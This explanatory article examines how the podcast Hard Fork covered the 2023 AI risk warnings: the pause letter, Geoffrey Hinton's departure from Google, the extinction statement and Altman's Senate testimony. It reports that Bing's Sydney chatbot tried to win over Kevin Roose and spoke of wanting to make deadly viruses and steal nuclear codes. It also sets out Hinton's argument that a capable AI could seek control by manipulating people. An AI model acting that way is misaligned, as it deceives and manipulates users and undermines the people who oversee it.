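# How the podcast Hard Fork covered Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google and the AI extinction warnings of 2023

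## The podcast, its hosts and the warnings of spring 2023

Hard Fork is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. The journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton hosted it from October 2022 until September 2026, and during that time artificial intelligence grew from one of its subjects into its main one. The show was about six months old when three public warnings brought the dangers of AI into mainstream news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In early May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published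 a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the argument over these warnings was about which dangers deserve attention. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as false information, bias and lost work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People who fear an existential catastrophe mostly worry about a very capable system that nobody has managed to align, but a poorly aligned chatbot can do harm today even if its capabilities are limited.

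### A crypto show that turned to AI

Roose and Newton first planned a show about crypto, not AI. Newton (2026) recalls in *What was Hard Fork?* that they pitched it in 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom, and assumed it would follow the effort to rebuild the internet on blockchains. Roose writes in *Leaving The Times* that the paper rejected their first pitch, a three-host roundtable called "Not Gonna Make It", which was then a taunt on Twitter aimed at people who had failed to buy into crypto. When Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, later gave up her own Times podcast, the paper gave her empty feed to Roose and Newton. Someone else was using their title by then, so they chose "Hard Fork", another crypto term. Roose says the early reviews came mostly from Swisher's listeners, who wanted to know how to get rid of the new hosts.

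Roose and Newton came to AI as reporters who knew the companies, not as scientists. Roose joined the Times in 2011 to cover Wall Street and had been a technology columnist there since 2017, according to Roush (2026) in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*. In 2020 he hosted Rabbit Hole, an audio series about how people become radicalized online. He had also written *Futureproof*, which he describes on his website as a guide to thriving alongside AI and automation, so he already had sources in the industry when AI became a major story. Newton covered the Arizona legislature before he moved to technology, spent seven years at The Verge and founded the newsletter Platformer in 2020. He was strongest on social media companies, and in the autumn of 2022 he broke a series of stories about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. He also had a background in improv comedy, which helps explain the show's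 tone.

Hard Fork covered generative AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which came out a few weeks after the podcast began. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Hard Fork*, a catalogue of the show's published descriptions, lists a 21 October 2022 episode with the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, titled "Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?" Newton writes that he and Roose began taking large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) extremely seriously after little time with ChatGPT, but the October episode shows their turn was more gradual than this suggests. The first ChatGPT episode followed on 9 December, and its description already included the question of what could go wrong.

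In the spring of 2023, Hard Fork was still a general technology show with a strong and growing interest in AI, though Roose says it later came to focus "pretty much exclusively" on the subject. Of the ten episodes from 31 March to 2 June, six have descriptions that open with AI. Three more mention it further down, after a leak of intelligence documents, a new social network and a health warning about social media. The show therefore had to divide its time between the warnings and other subjects.

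The guest list leaned towards people who build AI. By 2026 the hosts had interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI twice, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times, though Newton says the guests have also included academic researchers, teachers, students and doctors. He writes that "from the beginning" he and Roose questioned AI executives about how they planned to build their systems safely. He was recalling this in September 2026, when AI safety had become front-page news, so the claim is best checked against the episodes from 2023.

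Newton's column also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The disclosure gives no start date, so it is not evidence that this tie existed in 2023.

In June 2026 Roose announced that he and Newton were leaving to start a company. He expected to finish in August, but their last episode, "A.I. Safety Goes Mainstream + a 'Hard Fork' Exit AMA", came out on 18 September. On 1 October The New York Times announced on the *Hard Fork* feed that the writer Max Read would be guest host for the next few months.

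Roose and Newton took their new show, Machine Gods, to NPR, the American public radio network. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reported that NPR would handle distribution and advertising sales, that the hosts each own half of the company, and that Roose called their approach "AI realism". NPR (2026) promised two episodes a week from October and a radio version in early 2027. The show was running by November, when The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* billed Roose as co-host of Machine Gods.

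### Sydney

The hosts were already familiar with the subject when the warnings of 2023 came. About six weeks before the pause letter, one of them had become part of the news about AI.

On 10 February 2023 Hard Fork covered the new version of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which had a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The guests were Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Roose liked the product and wrote in the Times that it surpassed Google, but he took the verdict back a week later (Johnson, 2023, *Tech Columnist Has Trouble Sleeping After 'Chat' With Bing*).

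A two-hour conversation changed his mind. According to Podknife's *Is AI Moving Too Fast?*, a summary of an interview he gave soon afterwards, the chatbot began as a cheerful research assistant, then took on a persona named Sydney, professed its love for Roose, described a desire to engineer deadly viruses and steal nuclear codes, and said "I want to be alive." In Fortune, Mollman (2023) quoted Roose as saying he was "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

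In the column passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023), Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He now worried that the technology would learn to influence its users. The chatbot had spent an evening trying to win over Roose, who was married. Because Microsoft had not intended this behavior, it was an alignment problem, unlike the more familiar fault of a search engine that returns inaccurate results.

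Two episodes followed. The first, "The Bing Who Loved Me", came out on 17 February, and two days later the Times ran it again on The Daily, its flagship news podcast. In the description there, The New York Times' *Sunday Special* (2023), the paper advertised the episode partly through the hosts' change of mind, saying that the tool seemed more powerful and more unsettling than they "initially believed". The second, on 24 February, was called "Kevin Killed Sydney", presumably a joke about the limits that Microsoft had just put on the chatbot. The company was already loosening some of them, according to the reading list preserved by the podcast site listen.style. The episode's description says that Bing's AI "isn't sentient" but is "more than glorified autocomplete".

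Many people thought Roose had made a fool of himself. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, complained that readers would not learn from him what artificial intelligence is or what these models can do. That is a fair criticism of a very long transcript and a frightened column, but it does not explain away the chatbot's behavior, which other testers also saw. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, an NPR story, describes how the same chatbot compared the reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien was rattled even though he knew that the software could not think or feel.

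Newton now says the Sydney conversation "brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream", and he reads the ridicule as an early case of commentators refusing to admit that anything important was happening. He is not a neutral judge of his co-host's most famous story, and GPT-4 came out between the Sydney conversation and the pause letter, so the effects of the conversation and the release are hard to separate. It is clearer that by the end of February Roose had said in print that an AI system had frightened him, and had drawn a good deal of ridicule for it. He had reason to take later warnings seriously, and he knew that people who gave them could be ridiculed.

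The show kept covering AI in March. The guest on 10 March was Don Beyer, a congressman who was studying AI, and the episode description also listed a segment on "chatbots gone rogue". The 17 March episode covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that week. According to its description, the model passes standardized tests, builds websites, hires workers through the errand app TaskRabbit and is "equal parts fascinating and terrifying", while the AI arms race "is only accelerating". Later that month, the pause letter called on labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

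### The warnings and the episodes, side by side

The table lists the three warnings alongside the ten episodes that the show published between 31 March and 2 June 2023. The episode entries are based on descriptions collected by MyPodcastData.

| Date (2023) | Warning or episode | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| March | WARNING: the pause letter | The Future of Life Institute asks labs to halt their largest training runs for at least six months |
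| 31 March | Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on Bard | Google's chief executive on balancing innovation and safety |
| 7 April | A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein | The Times columnist on researchers who press on despite the risks, and on what government can do |
| 14 April | Inside the Hunt for the Discord Leaker | Leaked intelligence and Twitter, with a closing item on AI and "Westworld" |
| 21 April | The Most Amazing – And Dangerous – Technology In the World | A repeat of Klein's interview with the historian Chris Miller about computer chips |
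| 28 April | Deepfake Drake | A viral song with synthetic voices, a round of headlines and the end of the BuzzFeed era |
| Early May | WARNING: Hinton's exit from Google | News breaks that Hinton has left and wants to speak about AI's dangers |
| 5 May | Bluesky Has the Juice + A.I. Jobs Apocalypse | A new social network, then AI's effect on work |
| 12 May | Google's A.I. Bonanza | Google's new AI products and a ride in a driverless car |
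| 19 May | Mr. Altman Goes to Washington | OpenAI's chief executive asks Congress for regulation |
| 26 May | The Surgeon General's Social Media Warning + A.I.'s Existential Risks | Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on how AI could lead to a doomsday scenario |
| 30 May | WARNING: the extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 2 June | A.I.'s Inner Conflict | The statement, alongside a lawyer's ChatGPT-written brief full of invented cases |

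The Cotra interview, the only segment in these weeks with existential risk in its title, appeared four days before the extinction statement, so the hosts did not book her in response to the statement.

Only the last of the three warnings appears in any of the ten descriptions. None of the descriptions mentions Hinton or the pause letter.

### What a description can prove

That silence is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten episodes run to about ten hours and forty minutes of audio, while their descriptions would fit on two or three pages. The recordings still exist, but The New York Times' *Hard Fork* page on Apple Podcasts directs listeners to the paper's subscription app for past episodes. Only the title, date, running time and a short summary with the names of guests are freely available. The original descriptions usually ended with a list of related articles, which can reveal a topic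 that the summary omits. MyPodcastData's copies of the ten descriptions preserve only the list for 19 May, which includes an item on Altman's proposal that AI developers should need government licenses.

An episode description is good evidence that the show planned a segment and booked a guest, and it shows how the show promoted the subject. It cannot establish what either host said, how long they spent on the subject or whether they agreed. The question that closes one summary ("Is Google pulling ahead in the A.I. arms race?") is meant to attract listeners and may not match anyone's opinion. A description also cannot show that a subject never came up. The episodes of 28 April and 26 May both included HatGPT, a game in which the hosts draw headlines out of a hat and improvise on them, and the summaries do not list the headlines. The hosts could have spent a few minutes on Hinton or the pause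 letter in any of these episodes without the description mentioning it. Evidence of what the hosts actually said has to come from people who quoted the episodes and from what Roose and Newton wrote or said elsewhere.

Even a reliable quotation from the show needs careful handling because it may not reflect a host's settled view. In a 2023 interview with Longform, a podcast about nonfiction writing, Roose said that print pieces feel permanent and definitive, whereas podcast hosts can return to a subject and change their minds. They can tell listeners, "I don't know what to make of this, ask me again in a month." Newton added that audiences rather like hearing people talk about things they don't quite understand, which surprised him.

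The contrast with print describes how the two men used the show, but it is a little too simple, because Roose's quickest reversal of 2023, on Bing, took place in his newspaper column. A position that either man repeated over several episodes, or also put in writing, deserves more weight than a single remark from April 2023, which is evidence of what he thought that week.

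## The pause letter and the interview with Google's chief executive

The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on Wednesday 29 March 2023, two days before Hard Fork published its interview with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The signatories called for a pause of at least six months that would begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

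During the pause, labs could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, enforced by outside auditors, so that any system built under them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high bar for systems that, according to the letter, not even their creators could understand. The pause was to last "at least" six months, which left open what would happen if that was not enough. The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm, fund safety research and help people tell synthetic media from real media.

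### Near-term disruption and loss of control

The main reason for the pause was a race among the labs, which the signatories described as out of control. They asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, and whether it should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and risk losing control of civilization. Propaganda and job losses were near-term dangers in 2023, while the other two were existential risks.

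The pause suits one kind of danger better than the other. Stopping the training of larger models does nothing about propaganda that people write with GPT-4, though watermarks and liability might. A limit on training makes most sense if the danger grows as systems become more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had published an analysis of the letter, made a similar complaint on a podcast. According to the episode notes, *[Interview w/ Zvi Mowshowitz] Should we halt progress in AI?*, he thought the letter conflated societal disruption with misaligned AI, and that this must have been done deliberately to attract more signatures.

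The list of signatories makes that guess plausible. It included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Three research scientists at DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, also signed. Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton did not. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute reported 27,565 by 5 May. Some of the early names were false. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people maliciously added names before the staff were ready to check them.

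Several researchers objected to the letter, which had cited their work. The best known were four of the researchers who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They blamed the harms of AI on the people and companies that deploy it, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency and exploitative labor practices, according to the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

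Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the letter also cited, objected for a different reason. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that AI does not need human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. In her view, separating present harms from future catastrophe is a mistake, because systems already in use can make a catastrophe more likely.

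Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing a paper only implied that its authors supported the sentence citing it, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The institute added in its FAQ that the two were not mutually exclusive. This is true, but the critics were complaining about which risks got attention. The institute had put a demand about future systems at the top of the letter, and the news coverage focused on that demand.

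### What the hosts asked Pichai

The summary of the 31 March episode leaves out the letter, but The New York Times included an article about it in the reading list. Much of the interview was about business. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* describes long discussions of Google's new chatbot Bard, competition with OpenAI and Microsoft, and how chatbots would affect web publishers. Pichai denied issuing a "code red" over ChatGPT but acknowledged that others at Google might have sent emails saying there was one.

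Roose asked Pichai what he thought of the letter and of slowing the development of big models for six months. Pichai recalled that Musk had been deeply worried about AI safety eight years earlier, and he thought the concern had merit, even if he might not agree with all the details. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, quotes him as saying that the people behind the letter had meant it as "a conversation starter".

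Roose then asked whether Google would pause. Pichai said it was not clear to him how anyone would carry out a pause. Roose suggested that Pichai could email his engineers and tell them to take a six-month break. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on. Roose called this a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all the labs stopped but each lab loses by stopping alone. Pichai thought there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

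The email question was a good one because it made Pichai turn from the practical difficulty of stopping, which was small for Google alone, to the commercial cost of being the only company to stop. But the hosts did not press him further. The signatories had already asked governments to step in if the labs could not agree, so the obvious next question was whether Google would support a moratorium. Another was whether Google would stop if OpenAI and Microsoft did. Neither host is on record as asking either question. Pichai said only that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well, which committed Google to very little.

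Pichai also deserved a challenge when he cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California as a model for voluntary frameworks. Biologists met there to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. In its FAQ, published on the same day as the episode, the institute cited the same meeting as a precedent for a pause, because scientists had halted experiments while they worked out the rules. Pichai's example therefore counts against his claim that a pause could not work without governments. It is an imperfect precedent for either side, since most of those biologists were not competing to sell a product.

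Roose pressed harder on long-term risk. He asked Pichai how likely it was that a more advanced AI could lead to the destruction of humanity. Pichai answered that there was "a spectrum of possibilities" and that this outcome was within the range, but he gave no number. He thought progress could go very far within two years. It could also hit a wall after two more generations of models, though he doubted it would. He was hopeful because AI, like climate change, affects everyone. Since no one can make AI safe alone, he expected people to work together over time.

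Roose found it odd that Pichai wanted people to be concerned about AI yet took comfort from their concern. Pichai replied that people get such things wrong by not worrying about them. That is a reasonable answer, but it explains only why worry is useful, and a worried company can still take part in a race. Climate change is also a strange reason for optimism about collective action, given how long countries have struggled to cut emissions. The hosts apparently did not challenge the comparison, and they did not get the number they wanted.

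In the same interview, Pichai promised that a more capable version of Bard was coming soon. This was consistent with his kind words about the letter, because Bard ran on a lightweight model and an improved version could still be weaker than GPT-4. He also said that Google had deliberately not yet connected Bard to its most capable models. Still, listeners heard him approve of the spirit of a slowdown while Google was trying to catch up.

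### Newton's case for slowing down

On 30 March, before the episode came out, Newton supported the letter in a Platformer column, *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. He wrote that four months earlier he might have shrugged at the progress of AI. Since then, ChatGPT had appeared and several rivals had followed, a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat had fooled him, and tech companies had been cutting their AI ethics teams. Someone had also leaked a language model made by Meta, and someone else soon had it running on a laptop.

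Newton saw the letter as at least a milestone in the spread of "existential AI dread" to the mainstream, but he also had criticisms to report. He relayed the linguist Emily Bender's verdict that it was a "hot mess", and her argument that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. He found the false signatures embarrassing for a group that worries about deception, and he applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk said. He also took seriously the Times columnist Ezra Klein's argument that business models matter more than speed, because an AI system funded by advertising could become dangerously good at manipulating people however slowly it arrives.

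Newton supported the pause anyway. His main reason came from years of reporting on social media, where lies had spread faster than moderators could deal with them and slowing viral posts had helped. He thought AI could soon move faster than society's ability to process it, and that a short pause was a small request. He named four areas of concern, which were the job market, the information environment, cybersecurity and geopolitics. He did not include human extinction, and he wrote that he did not know whether AI would cause the havoc that "some alarmists" predicted. So Newton endorsed the most prominent warning about loss of control largely because of nearer dangers, which the letter also raised.

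Newton also had in mind a slightly different slowdown from the one in the letter. The signatories wanted labs to stop training larger models. Newton first described the request as a pause in development, but by the end of the column he was writing about slowing down their release. A pause on releases gives schools, newsrooms and governments time to adapt, which was what Newton cared about most. It does much less for someone who fears that a lab could lose control of a system before selling it, because the lab can go on training in private.

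A release delay would also fit the proposal that Newton discussed at greatest length. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who had been on the GPT-4 red team (a group that attacks a system before launch to find its weak points), thought such testing was too narrow. He wanted developers to bring in experts from fields such as education and journalism before a release, so that they could prepare their institutions and use the model to build defenses, an approach he called "violet teaming". Newton thought this would be only part of the regulation needed, and he left open whether a new agency should be the regulator. He offered no answer to the problem Pichai had raised, that one company might stop while its competitors carry on.

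### Ezra Klein, a week later

Klein was the guest on 7 April. The episode lasted just over an hour, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity* (2023), and included a segment on Roose's attempt to accept his phone addiction. Only the description and the reading list show what the hosts and Klein discussed.

The first theme was why people build a technology they consider dangerous. Klein had spent years talking to AI researchers, many of whom, according to the description, find the prospect of discovery "too sweet to ignore", whatever the risks. Pichai's explanation was competition. If competition alone drives the labs, an agreement that binds all of them would remove the problem. But researchers drawn to the discovery itself would still want to continue, so a government would have to restrain them as well as the companies' pursuit of profit.

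The reading list preserved by listen.style included blunter statements about existential risk than any Pichai had made. It linked to a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity. It also linked to an argument that natural selection favors AI over humans. But the episode also covered business models and steps government could take, and the list included the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

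In July 2023, Klein told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he thought "We're going to slow you down" was a weak political position. He preferred to make companies meet a standard before they could release a product, which would slow them down as a result. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain why a system behaves as it does. If Congress required it, developers would have to slow down because they did not yet know how to achieve it. He may have told Hard Fork something similar in April, but the later interview does not prove that he did.

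### The case against a pause, and the replies

Many critics thought nobody could enforce a pause. Bill Gates said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should (Pringle, 2023, *'It won't solve the challenges'*). Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Altman made a similar complaint at MIT in April, saying the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

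The institute gave a decent answer to the question of definition in its FAQ. It said that most researchers accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above a threshold that very few developers could reach. It would have been better to put this in the letter. But a threshold only defines what the labs may not do, and somebody still has to check that they comply. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to compete. That relief would come only after the labs had reached an agreement, and Pichai's difficulty was how to get one.

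Altman said at MIT that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, which meant the leading lab was, for the moment, doing roughly what the signatories wanted. But outsiders had only his word for it, which showed how hard it would be to check whether labs were complying with a pause.

Others worried that rivals would carry on during a pause. The newsletter post *No to the AI Pause* included the argument that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any task, would gain a massive advantage because it could use that AI to build better versions. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. In *Should we halt progress in AI?*, Mowshowitz wrote that he thought China was well behind, partly because of export controls, and would benefit if everybody stopped. He also expected the pause to delay GPT-5 by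 less than six months, because OpenAI could spend the time improving its methods and learning from GPT-4.

These replies are convincing about a six-month pause, but they also weaken the case for one. If the labs could do most of their other work during the pause, they would lose little, and the world would gain little extra time before the next model. A longer pause would delay the next model further but give rivals more chance to catch up. Mowshowitz partly answered this by arguing that even a failed attempt would give the companies practice in cooperating before they faced a more serious problem. That seems to be the best argument for a short pause, though it is much more modest than the letter's.

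The third objection was to the people behind the letter. Musk had AI ambitions of his own, and Newton repeated a report in Forbes that he was the institute's primary funder. Reuters published much the same claim, then corrected it to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor, not the primary one. Tegmark called it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. The institute said its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Musk's interests are a good reason to distrust him, but they do not explain why Bengio and Russell signed or affect whether larger models were dangerous. Newton likewise discounted Musk and accepted the argument.

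No major lab adopted the pause, although Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a very substantial delay in such a close race but still considered a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

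## Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google and the episodes of May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for half a century when he left Google. A neural network is a mathematical model, loosely inspired by the brain, that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Hinton began working on them in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in the idea. In 2012 two of his doctoral students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet. It did much better than the existing technology, Hinton recalls in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Google paid $44 million for the company the three had founded, and Sutskever later became chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award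 with Yoshua Bengio and another colleague.

On Monday 1 May 2023 the Times published an interview with Hinton by Cade Metz, a technology correspondent at the paper. Hinton, 75, told Metz that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had been a vice president and engineering fellow there, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

Most of the dangers Hinton described were near-term. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported Hinton's fear that fake text and images would leave the average person unable "to know what is true anymore". Hinton thought AI would take over drudge work and perhaps much more, and he found it hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing it. He also feared that machines would become more intelligent than people, which he had until recently thought was 30 to 50 years away or more.

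Hinton had not signed the pause letter. According to Metz's report, he did not want to criticize Google or other companies in public until he had quit. He now said companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". This condition is stricter than a six-month pause because it has no end date. Yet he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that the race with China left no chance of a pause.

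### What he said about Google

Many people took the resignation as an attack on Google. IET, the British engineering institution, contrasted it with the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the researchers behind *Stochastic Parrots*, who had left Google after a bitter dispute over that paper. Hinton objected to the comparison with a whistleblower's exit on the day the interview appeared, tweeting that Metz had implied he left to criticize Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about AI without considering how this affected the company, which had "acted very responsibly". He also said in The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023) that praise for Google would be more credible from someone who no longer worked there, and that employees censor themselves.

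Hinton had already spoken publicly about the future of AI while he worked at Google. In March, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less and that computers might soon find ways to improve themselves. Leaving the company allowed him to speak more bluntly about it.

Hinton qualified his defense of Google in the Times interview, saying the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. After Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, he said, Google began racing to release the same kind of product, and the competition might be impossible to stop. So he blamed the race more than the company, much as Sundar Pichai had on Hard Fork a month earlier. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked Hinton for a decade of contributions and told Fortune that Google remained committed to "a responsible approach".

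### How he changed his mind

For nearly all of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain was better than any computer model of it. He thought that making the models more like brains would make them more capable, and he saw no hurry to worry about the result. He began to doubt this assumption around 2022 because of what he saw in large language models. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he gave the example of PaLM, a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. He still thought the models were inferior to the brain in some ways, but he told Metz that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better".

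He had two reasons for thinking so. The first was how fast the models learn. A large model that has finished its training can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Critics had long said that neural networks need far more examples than a person does, but Hinton thought it was fairer to compare a trained model with an adult, who also brings years of learning to a new task.

His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. A model's knowledge consists of numbers, the strengths of its connections. Engineers can run many identical copies on different machines, give each copy different data, and combine the resulting changes to those numbers, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People have to explain things to each other slowly, in words, because no two brains are wired alike. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the copies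 to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

This describes a model's training better than its use. A chatbot in 2023 did not normally learn from one customer and immediately pass the lesson on to the rest. But Hinton's point was about how much a single system could come to know, which depends on its training.

Hinton told Metz to compare the technology of five years earlier with the present and project the difference forward. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in a passage that Fortune (2023) also quoted. He added that the systems were very close to human intelligence and would go well past it.

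A system could know more than people do without seeking power over them. At a conference two days after the Times interview, Hinton explained why it might seek that power. According to MIT Sloan, he argued that control would be a useful subgoal for a system able to set its own, since more control helps with almost any other goal. The system could get that control by manipulating people. He thought humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

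The extrapolation is the weaker part of Hinton's argument. Five years of rapid progress did not guarantee five more, and Pichai had told the hosts that progress might stall. The argument about subgoals does not depend on any date, though it assumes that developers will build systems that pursue goals on their own. In May 2023 the popular chatbots mostly answered questions, but Hinton was already worried about the next step, letting AI systems run the code they write.

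### What Hard Fork did with the news

Hard Fork's next episode came out four days after the interview. The New York Times' *Bluesky Has the Juice + A.I. Jobs Apocalypse + Hard Questions* lists segments on Bluesky and on AI and work, along with a new feature in which the hosts gave listeners advice. The reading list for the jobs segment included links about IBM's pause in hiring for roles that AI might take over and about Chegg, an education company whose chief executive said ChatGPT was hurting sales.

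On 12 May the hosts discussed the products Google had just announced at its annual conference, including AI that writes emails and makes slides. They also rode through San Francisco in a driverless car called Banana Slug and interviewed Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of its maker, Cruise. The New York Times's reading list for the episode included a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that open-source AI left the company with little protection from competitors. Hinton had just said that this competition might be impossible to stop, but his name does not appear in either episode's summary or reading list.

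The missing links matter because the reading list for the Pichai interview included the pause letter, even though the summary did not. There is no record of a segment on Hinton's departure in either episode, and a long discussion seems unlikely, but the hosts may have mentioned it in passing. The jobs segment would have been the natural place to do so, since Hinton had raised the same worry that week.

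Other technology shows that covered much the same topics did list the story. The podcast network TWiT (2023) included Bluesky, IBM, Chegg and Hinton in the notes for an episode of 3 May. That week's episode of the Vergecast, The Verge's *Bluesky's rise and AI's fall*, also led with Bluesky and linked to an article on Hinton's exit. Part of the difference is format, because both published longer lists of headlines than Hard Fork, which usually built an episode around three subjects. Still, Hard Fork's hosts had three subjects to choose that week and apparently did not choose Hinton's exit.

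The Times covered Hinton in Metz's report and in an episode of The Daily, *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets*, in which Metz spoke to Hinton about his warning. In February, The Daily had run Hard Fork's episode on Sydney, which was Roose's story. Hinton's departure was Metz's story, and the hosts may have felt that their colleague had covered it sufficiently. That is a guess, but it fits the record better than a lack of interest in AI risk, because they gave a segment to existential risk before the end of the month.

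### Altman in the Senate

Hard Fork discussed regulation on 19 May. Three days earlier, Sam Altman had testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful, and that his worst fear was the industry causing significant harm to the world.

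The senators were delighted. *EP 5* of the podcast series The Last Invention (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025) replays the moment when Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. His biographer Keach Hagey explains on the podcast that Altman had met many lawmakers privately beforehand and walked them through the technology. They were afraid of looking foolish, as some had when they questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook, and Altman helped them feel better informed.

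The hosts' guest was Cecilia Kang, who covered technology and regulation for the Times. According to the description at MyPodcastData, she was there to help them understand whether Congress would actually act, after many earlier proposals to regulate technology had failed. That was the right question to ask about a hearing at which nearly everyone agreed.

Mills and colleagues say that none of the broad protections Altman advocated became law. Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his testimony. He said it had not done so because the technology moved quickly and because it was difficult to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say such proposals could favor the leading labs over smaller competitors.

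Altman's license would also have left Hinton's main problem unsolved. As the Times summarized it, the license would cover the release of models. Hinton worried that people might be unable to control AI systems, and a lab can lose control of a system it has never released. He had also told Metz that regulation might fail because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can tell whether a company or country is working on the technology in secret.

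### Another resignation, three years later

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. His post had 159 million views by the time *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) discussed it three days later.

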